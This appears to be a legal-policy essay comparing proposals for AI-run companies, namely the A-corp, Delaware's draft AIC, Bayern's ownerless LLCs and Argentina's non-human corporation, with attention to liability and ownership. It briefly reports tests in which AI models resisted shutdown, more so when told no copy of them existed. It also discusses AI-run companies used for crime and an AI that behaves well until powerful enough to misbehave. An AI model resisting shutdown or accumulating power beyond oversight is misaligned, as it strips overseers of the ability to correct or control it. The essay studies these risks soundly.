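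"Thick" identity picks out the AI agent itself, as an actor with stable and coherent goals. Identifying the agent matters because owners cannot watch every decision, and making them pay for harm they could not have prevented deters nobody. The paper compares the agent to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. The employer may be liable if it supervised the employee badly, but the law also punishes the employee, who could have chosen not to kill. The comparison assumes that AI agents respond to penalties, which is disputed.

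Even if AIs do respond to penalties, a penalty has to fall on the right one. Suppose Betty misbehaves and everyone blames her identical twin, Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If the twins care only that one of them gets what she wants, a court would have to punish both to deter either. Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair of twins. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, on models that had resisted being shut down. The models resisted more when told that no other copy of them existed, which suggests that some treat a copy's survival as partly their own.

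### How an A-corp would work

An A-corp would be a legal person with the usual powers of a company. Anyone forming one would have to disclose its human owners, which many American states do not require for an LLC. A sale of an A-corp would take effect only once the parties recorded it publicly, as with land. Each A-corp would also have a unique number, because trade names are easy to confuse.

An ordinary company acts through people whose office and authority others can check. AI agents have no legal identity to check, so an A-corp would act through digital certificates. When the company is formed, its AI manager would receive a private key, a secret code that lets it sign for the company with a signature nobody else can forge. A public registry would hold the matching public key, which lets anyone verify a signature without learning the secret. Web browsers use the same technique to confirm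 that a bank's website is real.

An act with a valid signature would count as the A-corp's own, so the company could not escape a contract by arguing that one of its AI agents had exceeded its role. That would settle Petrin's question of whether a supplier can rely on the authority that software appears to have, because the supplier could check the registry and get an answer in milliseconds.

The manager can also give other AI agents tokens, which are digital permissions limited by purpose, amount or time. Suppose a bakery is an A-corp. Its owner gives the master key to an AI manager, which can then make any contract the bakery can legally make. The manager gives a purchasing agent a token to buy ingredients and packaging, for up to $10,000 an order, until December 31. The purchasing agent gives a cheaper AI agent a token to reorder paper bags, for up to $100 an order, until Friday.

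If the cheaper agent orders $80 of bags on Thursday, the supplier's software checks the token and accepts the order. The software rejects a $400 order for bags because it exceeds the token's spending limit. It also rejects an $80 order for sugar, or any order on Saturday, because the token doesn't allow them. If the accepted order leads to a dispute, an investigator can trace the signature from the cheaper agent's token to the purchasing agent's, then to the manager's key, the bakery and its owner.

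None of these caps applies to the manager, which could spend everything the bakery has. An owner who wanted a limit could presumably keep the master key and give the manager a token instead, but would then have to approve anything above the token's limit. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib describe no procedure for cancelling a master key once an owner has handed it over, though they assume that the owner can take the company's assets as dividends and close it.

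They are also not quite consistent about how public the owner's name would be. They want owners to identify themselves and record transfers publicly, but they compare an A-corp's credential to a credit card, which a shop can accept without learning much about the holder. If the credential worked that way, normally only investigators would learn who the owner is. A register that anyone can search would be better for an injured stranger whose case the police aren't investigating.

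### Whether owning resources creates coherent agents

Tying acts to owners through a registry is fairly straightforward. The bolder claim is that A-corps would also produce thick identity, without anyone having to work out an AI agent's goals. An AI agent needs resources to pursue any goal, above all computing power, without which it cannot run. Under this system, AI agents would hold resources only through A-corps, and courts would take a company's assets if it broke contracts or injured people. An AI manager would therefore have reason to share full control only with AI agents whose goals matched its own, and to give others narrow permissions and audit them.

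In one example, an AI agent told to book a flight to Istanbul holds the key. A copy of the same model, told to book a flight to Copenhagen, asks for a share of control. The key holder might let the copy compare taxi prices to the airport and trust it with more later. If the key holder grants too much control, the two will race to spend the company's money on their separate goals, and the company will fail. The paper argues that, over time, the surviving A-corps would be those that behaved like single agents with coherent goals, and it calls A-corps "markets for personal identity".

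This argument rests on economic theory and the history of human firms, and nobody has tested it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib built an online simulation in which language models react to changing legal penalties. It is evidence about whether a model responds to incentives, but not about whether many AI agents would organise themselves into a coherent company. The trials of AI-run businesses so far give the argument little support. The café agent Mona lost track of its own purchases, and none of the models in the Bottleneck Labs test earned anything. These trials show that an AI agent in control of money does not automatically look after it, but they were short and each business had one AI agent in charge, so they are weak evidence about the long run.

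Human ownership weakens the mechanism. The owner is the residual claimant, so an AI manager has a stake in the company's money only while the owner leaves it there. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib concede in a footnote that an owner might take everything out and wind the company up. They suggest that owners of successful A-corps might instead pay the AI manager a kind of salary by letting it spend some of the assets on its own goals. Some owners might agree to this if it improved the company's performance. But the more the AI manager keeps for its own goals, the less the company works for its human owner. If the owner allows it nothing, the AI manager has much less reason to guard the company's money.

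Another difficulty follows from the story of the twins. One popular model might run thousands of A-corps for different owners. If its copies share goals, bankrupting one A-corp does little to set back those goals, because the others carry on pursuing them. The paper claims that A-corps can govern AI agents whether or not they care about their copies, "as long as those copies are contained within the same A-corp". The copies of a model that many unrelated businesses use would not meet that condition.

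Also, competition would eliminate only the companies that lose money. An A-corp that harms people will lose money if its victims notice, sue and win, but otherwise it may do better than its honest rivals. In 2018 the law professor Lynn LoPucki argued for banning algorithms from running businesses because such businesses would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that the A-corp would make AI agents easier to police. They expect honest A-corps, which profit from orderly trade, to help suppress rogue ones. They also propose controlling access to American markets and computing power to stop companies from fleeing to countries with lax rules.

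They give a similar answer to the fear that an AI might behave well only until it had enough power to misbehave, and that an A-corp would help it gain that power. They argue that such an AI would try to gather resources anyway, and that courts can see and seize what an A-corp owns. This is persuasive for money in a bank account, but less so for influence or for copies of the model running abroad.

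A registry that traced AI agents to their human owners would be useful even if A-corps never became coherent agents. In that case, however, the AI agents themselves would not be deterred, and the scheme would depend on the owners' incentives.

### Limited liability and compulsory registration

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would give A-corp owners ordinary limited liability, for two reasons. First, existing law can already hold owners personally liable when they deserve blame, such as when they underfund the company, mix its money with their own, order it to do wrong or negligently build a harmful system. Where no human could reasonably have prevented the harm, personal liability would seem unfair and would not make anyone more careful. Second, people need an incentive to register an A-corp rather than send out anonymous AI agents.

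The argument about deterrence is incomplete because an owner who cannot prevent an AI agent's mistakes can still decide not to use one, and strict liability is meant to influence that choice. The argument about incentives is stronger, but it would no longer apply once registration became compulsory, which Arbel, Goldstein and Salib also want eventually. If experience shows that owners should pay more, they would let courts pierce the corporate veil more readily or, at the extreme, end limited liability for A-corps.

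They favour a legal mandate because market pressure will not bring everyone into the registry. Lenders and suppliers will often insist on dealing with a registered A-corp, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle could not have done so. An AI agent might present forged credentials. Some buyers and sellers, such as money launderers, prefer not to know whom they are dealing with, and others avoid asking so that they cannot be blamed for what they did not know.

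The mandate would therefore bind both sides of a deal. AI agents would have to take economically significant actions through a registered A-corp and show its credentials, and businesses would have to check those credentials, as banks check their customers. A business that failed to check could share liability for any resulting harm. People buying things for themselves would face no new checks. A lighter version would cover only risky fields such as finance, healthcare and driving.

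Certificates suit contracts better than accidents or crimes. A supplier can refuse an unsigned order, but an AI agent breaking into a network has no reason to sign anything. Requiring certificates would make such an agent illegal but wouldn't reveal who sent it. In the home internet connection case, registration would help mainly because the services the AI agents used would have had to ask for credentials, which they could show to the FBI.

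### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban posted that an American state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency. Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, replied "On it!" and linked to the state's AI programme, Spotlight Delaware reported. In June a state committee that had studied the business uses of AI for a year proposed a bill.

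The June text, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the AIC inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials can waive some of the usual rules. On November 19 Quinn linked to this version and reported that the bill was still a draft that no legislator had introduced. Legislators expect to take it up in 2027. To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of both houses.

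Each AIC would have exactly one member, named in its public certificate of formation. The draft's definition of an AIC allows the member to be an individual or one of several kinds of Delaware company, but its sandbox rules accept only an "entity" as an applicant and define that word to exclude individuals. A person who wanted to own an AIC during the trial would first have to form an entity such as an LLC to own it.

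An AI agent would manage the company and be "an agent of the AIC". An AI agent is not a legal agent under present law, so the draft would change that by statute, making it easier for suppliers to hold the company to its deals. The AI agent would still own nothing. The draft also presumes that the agent knows whatever it can derive from its data and training, and that it intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, so an AIC accused of fraud could not defend itself simply by saying that no human knew. Ayres and Balkin proposed a similar presumption about intentions.

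The AI agent and the member would each have to document every action in a signed record. The company and its member would have to keep their records for at least two years after the trial ends. The draft does not require the AI agent to record its reasons, so if it changed supplier, the record would show the change but perhaps not the reason.

The backers have described broader powers for the AI agent than the bill gives it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that an AIC could sue at the AI agent's direction. Spotlight Delaware reports that the bill's main drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, also said an AI agent could file lawsuits. Under the June draft, only the member can start a lawsuit in the AIC's name.

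### What the member risks

Delaware requires no minimum capital for an ordinary LLC, but under the Delaware General Assembly draft, an AIC would have to be "adequately capitalized" at all times. This means it must be able to continue in business, have enough capital for its kind of business, and pay its debts on time. Its assets must exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount that the Secretary of State would set, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or cash equivalents. An AIC could not pay profits to its member if the payment would leave it inadequately capitalized.

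In return, the member would not be liable for the AIC's debts merely because it owns the company. While the AIC was adequately capitalised, a claimant also could not argue that the AIC was just its member's instrument, or that the AIC's acts were the member's own under agency law. If the AIC was short of capital when it acted, the claimant could make those arguments but would still have to prove them.

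Even if the AIC had enough capital, the member would be liable for using it to commit fraud or a willful violation of law. The draft defines "willful" broadly, to include cases where the person should have known the conduct was illegal. The member would also be liable for letting the company do business that the member knew or should have known fell outside its stated purpose. An owner who formed an AIC to sell software and failed to notice that it had begun selling medicines could lose protection from liability.

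Another clause could undo much of the protection. The member must add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and the AIC's creditors can enforce that duty. Suppose an AIC with $1 million loses a lawsuit for $3 million. It is now $2 million short of its debts and even further below the required minimum, so the winner could demand that the member make up the difference. The member would cite the clause under which it does not owe the company's debts. The member could also dissolve the AIC and rely on a clause that caps what it then owes at the assets it received after the dissolution. A court would have to decide which clause prevailed.

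The legal scholar Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would give its owners the intended protection, according to Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*. The drafters could settle this with one sentence, and their choice would largely determine how the AIC differs from an LLC for its victims.

### Admission, supervision and disclosure

A committee with ten voting members would admit companies to the trial. The Secretary of State would chair it, and the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court and the chair of the state's AI Commission would sit on it. The governor would appoint two lawyers and two people with experience of AI, and the Secretary of State would appoint the other two. The committee would normally decide within 30 days. It could exempt an applicant from Delaware rules the applicant had named, unless the agency in charge of a rule objected.

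Under the draft, applicants would have to show that they could switch the AI agent off, and explain what would happen to their customers and suppliers if the trial ended early. The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary chose, could suspend a company immediately and order its dissolution on reasonable grounds to believe that it was breaking the law, deceiving people or straying from its purpose. The company could appeal to the committee, whose decision would be final. A creditor, the Attorney General or the Secretary could also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC that lacked capital or acted unlawfully.

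Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to give its member's name and contact details and its registration number. It would have to state that the liability shield applies and that Delaware does not endorse the company, and explain when the trial period will end and where to complain. It would also have to warn that anyone who goes ahead agrees to bring disputes in the Court of Chancery. Appeals from that court go to the Delaware Supreme Court, whose chief justice would have a vote on which companies to admit.

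The draft allows an AIC to test its business only with a "counterparty", which it again defines as an entity. Under a literal reading, an AIC could sell to shops but not to individual shoppers. This may be a drafting error, since the draft also covers where counterparties can take consumer complaints. People who have no dealings with the company would receive no warning.

The draft excludes only banking outright. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run something as risky as a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz conceded that it could but did not believe a company would try. The committee could refuse such an applicant. The sandbox would last 30 months and each test up to 24 months. The act would expire 36 months after becoming law unless legislators extended it.

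### Supporters, critics and interests

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business regardless of the law. They write that if the United States offers these agents no accountable legal form, the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. Patrick Callahan, the state committee's chair, told its members that AI agents were already trading with no clear party to hold accountable, and mentioned that Morgan Stanley had given agents access to stock trading platforms. That is a poor example of missing accountability, because anyone with a complaint could sue Morgan Stanley. The argument applies better to AI agents with anonymous users, but those users are the least likely to apply for a supervised trial.

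Most criticism has been about the liability shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the shield seemed too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. On October 26 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, sent Governor Meyer a letter requesting documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He warned that his investigation could lead to a federal law restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

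An ordinary LLC that uses AI agents already protects its owner from its debts. The AIC would add protection against claims based on agency law or on the company being the member's instrument, and might also exempt the company from some state rules. The backers have not explained why a trial needs these additions, beyond Zeberkiewicz's remark that the shield is the incentive to take part. But an LLC has no minimum capital, no duty to log its decisions and no official who can suspend it immediately. If the duty to add capital stays in the final text, the AIC could be stricter than an LLC.

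Some of the people promoting the plan stand to gain from it. John Nay is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, the company leading the public-private partnership that is developing the framework. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that Norm Ai sells AI compliance software. Companies that must log and report what their AI agents do might well buy it. Nay's co-author, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, is Delaware's Secretary of State. Taxes and fees on companies bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and she told the AI Commission in June that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit".

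Under the draft, whoever holds her office would chair the committee, set the minimum capital and decide on suspensions. None of this makes the plan bad, and states often write company law with fees in mind. But the draft also exempts records that companies submit from Delaware's freedom of information law, so outsiders would depend on these officials to learn how the trial was going. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the end of the last test.

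### Who stands behind the owner

The two schemes differ most in who may own the company. An A-corp's owners must be identified humans, while an AIC's member, at least during the trial, would be another legal person. The draft stops one AIC from being the member of another, but the member could be an LLC that belongs to a second LLC, and so on. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note that Delaware does not require an LLC to name its owners when it forms, and that federal rules now exempt companies created in the United States from reporting theirs. A victim who looked up an AIC might therefore find the name of an LLC but be unable to find out who owns it.

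The draft does require an applicant to name an individual as its contact and disclose the criminal convictions of its key personnel. A member that wants to act through a representative must also appoint an individual to receive legal papers. None of these people has to own anything or pay for any harm. The committee could demand the names of the human owners, but the draft doesn't require it to, and doesn't bar an LLC that has no human owner. Requiring the name of every human owner up the chain of ownership would solve most of this problem. Even the A-corp's stricter rule would not stop a fraudster from paying somebody else to pose as the owner.

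An A-corp's owner can lose their stake in the company, and may owe more if a court pierces the corporate veil, which Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want courts to do aggressively. An AIC's member might owe more than an A-corp's owner because the member has a duty to add capital. But the member can add only what it can pay, and it may be an LLC with little money. The draft requires an applicant to prove that it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but does not clearly require it to remain so.

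The AIC is better designed for stopping a company quickly. Its member or the state can dissolve it at any time. An A-corp's owner can close it and courts can seize its assets, but the proposal gives no official the power to suspend it while a case is under way. Nothing in either scheme prevents a legislature from combining the A-corp's ownership rule with Delaware's power of suspension.

### The food company under each scheme

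If the food company were an A-corp, its single AI agent would probably hold the master key, and no spending cap would apply to it. The owner could have prevented the switch by keeping the key and giving the agent a token to buy only from approved suppliers. The sick customers could use the registry to find out who owned the company, though they could probably have found that out anyway. They would still collect at most $1 million of the $10 million they claim, unless a court pierced the corporate veil because the owner had underfunded the business.

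The AI agent's interest in protecting the company's assets would not necessarily have made it more careful either. Suppose the cheaper supplier saved the company $100,000 and carried a 5% chance of contamination. The expected harm to customers was 5% of $10 million, or $500,000. But the company could lose only the $1 million it had, so its expected loss was $50,000, less than the saving. An AI agent that guarded the company's money as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib hope would have switched suppliers.

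If the company were an AIC, its owner would have had to form an LLC to be its member. On a literal reading, the company could sell its food only to shops and restaurants. Under the committee's rules, the member would have to report the illnesses promptly. The Secretary of State could then suspend the company within hours, which might keep more people from falling ill. The signed record would show when the AI agent changed supplier. If the agent's data included safety warnings about that supplier, the law would presume that the company knew of them.

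The customers would then have a stronger claim for the missing $9 million, because they could argue that the member had to add capital. The member is an LLC, so if they won that argument, they could claim whatever the LLC owned. If the LLC had been set up just to hold the AIC and had no money left, the human owner would pay nothing more unless a court also pierced the LLC's veil.

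## The view that a company may have no human owner

A human owner who sits behind two LLCs and takes no part in the business contributes little beyond the starting money, so some people have concluded that a company could operate without one. An AI-run company with no owner would still own property, sign contracts and owe debts, but no human would hold a share in it or have an owner's power to close it. The legal person would be the company, not the AI system controlling it.

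The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law already allows a company to have no human owner. He described the method in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) and defended it against critics in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019). The later essay covers only what the statutes permit and leaves open whether legislatures should change them.

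### A company with no members

In Bayern's method, a founder first files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder then adopts an operating agreement (the private contract that governs how an LLC makes decisions) that commits the company to follow a particular piece of software's decisions. Next, the founder transfers to the LLC the machines that the software runs on and any rights in the software. Finally, the founder withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

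The software can be simple. Bayern's examples include an online broker of cloud storage and a network of vending machines that pays people in Bitcoin to restock the machines. But it needs a way to respond to lawsuits, because a court can rule against a defendant that never replies. The founder could arrange this in advance by putting a lawyer on retainer with authority only to defend claims.

Nobody disputes that one person can form an LLC or that an LLC can own computers. Bayern considers the objection that an agreement to follow a program's decisions may be too vague to enforce, and answers that courts enforce much vaguer agreements. Most of the argument is about whether the company can continue to exist after its founder withdraws.

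Bayern relies mainly on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA), a model statute that several states have adopted. Section 701(a)(3) dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. But many of RULLCA's rules are defaults, which apply only if the operating agreement does not replace them, and this one is not on the act's list of rules that no agreement can change. On his reading, the founder can therefore write an agreement that lets the company continue without members after the 90 days.

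He also finds support in other states' laws. Section 701(a)(4) of New York's statute dissolves an LLC that has no members, with exceptions. Virginia's statute allows an LLC to begin without members and sets no default deadline for replacing the last member to leave.

### Whether the company must dissolve

The lawyer Matthew Scherer rejects this view. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so he argues that a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. He also thinks courts would reject an LLC without members as an absurd result, whatever the wording of a particular clause.

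Bayern replies that a definition cannot override the sections that set the rules. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and its section on dissolution plainly allows for some LLCs to exist for a while without members. The drafters of uniform state laws have told one another since 1953 not to put substantive rules in definitions.

Even if Scherer were right, dissolution would only begin a period of winding up, in which the company can still sue, be sued and sell its property. Winding up can take years, and the people or systems in charge of it need not be members. The software could therefore control a dissolved LLC for some time, at least to close it down.

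Bayern also thinks judges would be reluctant to interfere. He imagines a robot-controlled LLC that buys a house for $350,000 and still owns it eight months later, when it is worth $390,000. If the neighbours then discover who controls the LLC and object, it is hard to see what wrong they have suffered or who should get the house. This is a good reason not to cancel the sale but a weaker reason to let the company continue, because a court could leave every past deal in place and order the company to wind up.

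The wording of the statutes favors Bayern's side of the argument about definitions. But the provisions he cites mostly deal with a gap before a member joins or between one member and the next, so they are weak support for a company that is meant never to have another member. He cites no court decision upholding such a company.

### Two companies that own each other

A founder can avoid the rule on companies without members by forming two LLCs, A and B, with operating agreements that put the same software in charge. The founder makes A a member of B and B a member of A, and then withdraws from both. Each LLC now has one member, so the rule applies to neither. Delaware's corporation law stops a company from using a subsidiary to vote its own shares, but Bayern says that LLC statutes typically contain no such ban.

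Even LoPucki, the most prominent opponent of companies without human owners, accepts in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that two LLCs that own each other would satisfy the New York and uniform acts, though he doubts that those acts permit an LLC with no members.

A third method keeps human members but makes them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC that pays 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum each to become members. Its operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change, and 20 have promised in advance to vote no, so no change can pass. Because this company still has human owners on paper, a law that requires every AI-run company to have a human owner, as the A-corp proposal does, would also have to specify what powers that owner must keep.

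Any of these arrangements needs only one state to allow it. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts decide questions about who runs a company by applying the law of the state where it was formed. If Virginia accepted an LLC without members, an Ohio court would normally treat it as a valid company.

### What a filing can prove

These rules make it hard to verify a claim that an AI agent "owns" an LLC. Only a legal person can be a member, so at most the agent controls a company that belongs to somebody else or to nobody. The public filing may not show which. RULLCA requires it to include basic details such as the company's name, address and registered agent, who receives its legal papers. The operating agreement, which would show whether software makes the decisions, stays private. Someone checking such a claim would need to see that agreement and find out who signed the filing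 and whether that person ever withdrew.

LoPucki tested how closely officials check company filings. He formed a Delaware company called BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate provided for management by BA 230 LLC instead of a board of directors. Delaware accepted the certificate and, later, an annual report that named no director. In August 2017 it still listed the corporation as in good standing. The test involved no AI, so it is evidence only of what a registry will accept.

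### LoPucki's case against ownerless companies

Bayern has suggested that ownerless companies add little risk, because a program can already do nearly everything a company can if one person is willing to lend it a company. LoPucki disagrees and would not allow ownerless companies even as an experiment. He expects them to do best in crime, where having no human to arrest is the greatest advantage.

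He first explains what a criminal program would gain from a company. Without one, a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom may be able to collect the money in Bitcoin, but it cannot lease an office, open a bank account or sue a customer who doesn't pay. It could steal or invent a human identity, but that is a crime, and business partners may eventually want to meet the person. A company gives the program a lawful identity, and nobody is surprised when different employees represent it.

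LoPucki then gives three reasons why removing the human makes things worse. Almost any human controller would refuse to do some things, but a program without sympathy may have no such limits. Fear of prison and of friends' disapproval can also restrain a human controller, but not a program. Finally, a program can be copied into a new company within an hour in some places, or for as little as $70 in others, while a human gang has to find recruits it can trust.

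The argument about fear is incomplete. LoPucki says that nothing can deter a program from its goals, but he distinguishes the goals from the means of reaching them. A program that needs money to pursue its goals has a reason to avoid methods that would lead a court to take the money. Fines might therefore work on an ownerless company that trades openly and keeps its assets where a court can seize them. They would do little against one that moves its money before the judgment, which is the kind of company LoPucki worries about.

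His first reason depends on how developers train AI systems. Many current models refuse some requests that a dishonest human would carry out, so it is no longer safe to assume that every human controller would behave more ethically than the software. But a founder who wanted a ruthless company could pick a model without such limits, and nobody inside the company could replace that model after the founder withdrew.

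Some ownerless companies could do good. Bayern suggests one that pays a grant to anybody who submits a mathematical proof that a computer can check. No trustee could divert the money to a friend. LoPucki accepts that donors might trust such a company more than a charity, since charities often ignore their donors' instructions. But if the grants became pointless, there might be nobody with the power to change the rules.

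### Competition to register companies

A state that banned ownerless companies would probably stop few of them and lose some registration fees. LoPucki explains that a company can usually do business in one place while remaining under the company law of the place where it registered. Governments compete for revenue from registrations, and he argues that this pushes them to ask fewer questions.

Copying makes the problem worse. He imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90% likely to ban AI-controlled companies. If a program had formed a company in each, one of the ten companies would, on average, remain legal. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one jurisdiction would not adopt the ban would be about 65%.

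Regulators would also struggle to find the companies they had banned. LoPucki cites research by J.C. Sharman and colleagues, who sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 incorporation services in 181 countries. Nearly half of the services did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none at all. The experiment is more than a decade old, and some countries have since tightened their rules.

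LoPucki listed four changes that would be needed: safety rules for advanced AI, a ban on algorithms controlling companies, disclosure of every company's real owners, and real-time international tracing of money. He doubted that they could come soon enough, and cited a forecast that gave an American disclosure bill a 1% chance of passing. Congress did pass a disclosure law, and its reporting duties began in 2024, but federal rules now exempt companies formed in the United States, so his doubts about disclosure have proved largely right.

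Countries can also act without relying on foreign registries, by controlling whom their own banks, cloud providers and large buyers may do business with. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a version of this, which would make access to American markets and computing power conditional on registering an A-corp. An ownerless LLC from a permissive jurisdiction would still legally exist, but it could not rent servers or open a bank account unless it named a human owner. The internal affairs doctrine would not protect it, because the doctrine decides which law governs a company's management and does not oblige a bank to accept the company as a customer.

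Sharman's work also shows where these checks could fail. He set up a Nevada company with a stand-in director and stand-in shareholders, so his name appeared on none of its formation papers. One of the five largest American banks opened an online account for it after seeing a scan of his driving licence that showed an old address. An ownerless company could hire somebody to send such a scan. To catch this, the bank would have to ask who owned the company and refuse the account if nobody did.

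A determined company could still accept cryptocurrency and run a downloadable AI model on its own machines. But it would lose most of its access to ordinary commerce, which LoPucki says is what makes a company valuable to a program. Conditions on access would therefore work fairly well against ownerless companies that want to trade with the public, but poorly against those that make all their money from online crime.

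### Who gets the profits and who owes the debts

The money an ownerless company earns belongs to the company. Because there are no owners to claim the surplus, it stays in the company until the software spends it, unless the operating agreement assigns it to somebody.

A founder could still profit from a company that no owner controls. LoPucki notes that the person who launches such a company could program it to pay them its spare cash. The uniform act may produce the same result without any programming. Its default rule, which Bayern's earlier article quotes, divides payouts equally among "members and dissociated members", and a founder who has withdrawn is a dissociated member.

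The founder's liability is less clear. LoPucki thinks avoiding liability would be one of the main reasons to launch an ownerless company. If a founder tells the software to make as much money as possible and it later commits a crime, a prosecutor may be unable to prove that the founder intended the crime. A lesser charge of recklessness might succeed, and victims could sue for negligence, arguing that no careful person would have released the software without supervision. Germany already has a similar rule for its limited companies. Shareholders who deliberately or through gross negligence leave the management to someone ineligible to be a director must compensate the company for any damage that person causes by breaching their duties.

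A victim can bring these claims only if they can find the founder. LoPucki describes how a founder could avoid them too, by using another company to launch the business, having that company give up every remaining right, and then dissolving it. The victim could then sue only the ownerless company, unless a court was willing to look behind the dissolved one. A legislature that wanted to permit ownerless companies could prevent this by making a named human liable for as long as the company exists, which Argentina's bill did only in part.

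### Argentina's non-human corporation

Javier Milei's government sent a bill to Argentina's Congress in May 2026 as part of a new companies law to replace one from 1972. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), the bill would create a "non-human corporation" that is run by AI agents or robots and can hold assets and sign contracts. Human shareholders would be optional. The government hopes to attract AI ventures with this type of company, a low corporate tax rate and a promise not to regulate AI itself.

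The most autonomous version is modelled on a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, whose rules run as code on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. According to legal analyses of the draft summarised by The Next Web, even this version needs several humans. A legal representative must act for the company whenever the law requires a person's signature. A promoter, who sets the company up, has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. The company also needs a human compliance officer where anti-money-laundering rules apply. Directors must still answer for any AI system they set up or oversee.

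Each of these duties is narrow. If the promoter orders $200,000 of equipment while setting up the company and the company never pays for it, the supplier can pursue the promoter's own house and savings. If the company injures a customer three years later, the promoter's liability for its formation does not obviously help that customer. The representative signs documents, and the compliance officer looks for laundered money. Nothing in the analyses suggests that either would owe damages for a bad decision by the software. The rule about directors would cover such a decision only in a company that has a director.

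This may explain why Argentine reporting described the same draft more starkly. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported that the original text let AI systems make administrative decisions without specifying that a responsible human was needed. Both accounts can be right if the humans in the draft only signed papers and started the company, and none was accountable for how it was run.

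### The bill in the Senate

The minister for deregulation, Federico Sturzenegger, defended the plan before senators on June 24. He saw no reason to think that non-human companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The bill then stalled, but the government's allies revived the committee debate on August 11 despite continuing criticism (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

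Eight days later the government gave way on the main point. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, told the committee that automated companies would need a responsible person, so that someone could be held liable. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) also reported that the main change would concern automated companies. Bullrich gave no final wording, and iProfesional expected no vote in the full Senate before the second week of September. On September 27 the news agency EFE still described the plan as a bill, in a report that ABC Color published as *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). The phrase "laboratory of artificial impunity" comes from experts EFE interviewed.

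Bullrich left open whether the responsible party must be human. She spoke of responsible humans, but also said the management body should include at least one *persona jurídica*, a juridical person such as a company, able to control automated systems. If the law lets one company take responsibility for another, a founder could appoint a shell company with no money. Unless the law forbids it, the second company could itself be automated, and the two would resemble Bayern's pair of LLCs. Requiring a natural person, or a company with a human owner and enough capital, would prevent this.

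### Milei, Harari and Suleyman

Milei argues that a defined legal category makes AI-run businesses easier to regulate. AI agents will do business anyway, and a regulator can do more with a named company than with an anonymous program.

He is right that a name helps. A registered company has an address for legal papers and may have a bank account that a court can freeze. But an AI-run company with a human owner has these too, so the argument supports compulsory registration but gives no reason to make human shareholders optional. It also shares a weakness with the similar argument for Delaware's AIC, because those who most want to stay anonymous are the least likely to register.

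A better argument for Milei's category would be that some AI agents will end up without an owner whatever the law says, perhaps because their owner has died or abandoned them. A legal form for these agents would at least give victims a defendant. This argument would justify a procedure for putting ownerless software under the control of a court or public trustee, which is a much smaller step than inviting founders to create ownerless software.

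The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that removing a clearly accountable human from a company's decisions creates the gap in liability that company law exists to prevent. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company. Harari pointed out that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and went on to rule the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", after the city the company built on the ruins.

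The example does not fit Harari's argument well. The Dutch East India Company had human directors, human investors and a human governor who led the attack. They escaped punishment because no court with power over them wanted to punish them. This is stronger evidence that a company can grow too powerful for the state to control than that accountable humans keep companies in check. Harari's general point does not need the example, because it rests on the fact that a prosecutor cannot jail software.

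Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop, and has urged developers to resist any illusion that their systems are near-persons with rights. This is a stronger objection to giving legal personhood to an AI system than to Argentina's bill, under which the company would hold the rights. Supporters of the bill could agree with him about the status of AI agents and still say that a company may follow an agent's instructions. He would then have to explain why such a company needs a human owner, and Harari's worry about accountability is a more direct reason than the agent's legal status.

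### The food company without its owner

Suppose the food company's owner had used Bayern's method to withdraw two years before the AI agent changed suppliers, leaving the $1 million in the business. The sick customers could still sue the company and collect at most $1 million of the $10 million they claim. Limited liability would normally have protected the owner from paying the rest, so in most cases removing the owner would not reduce what the customers receive.

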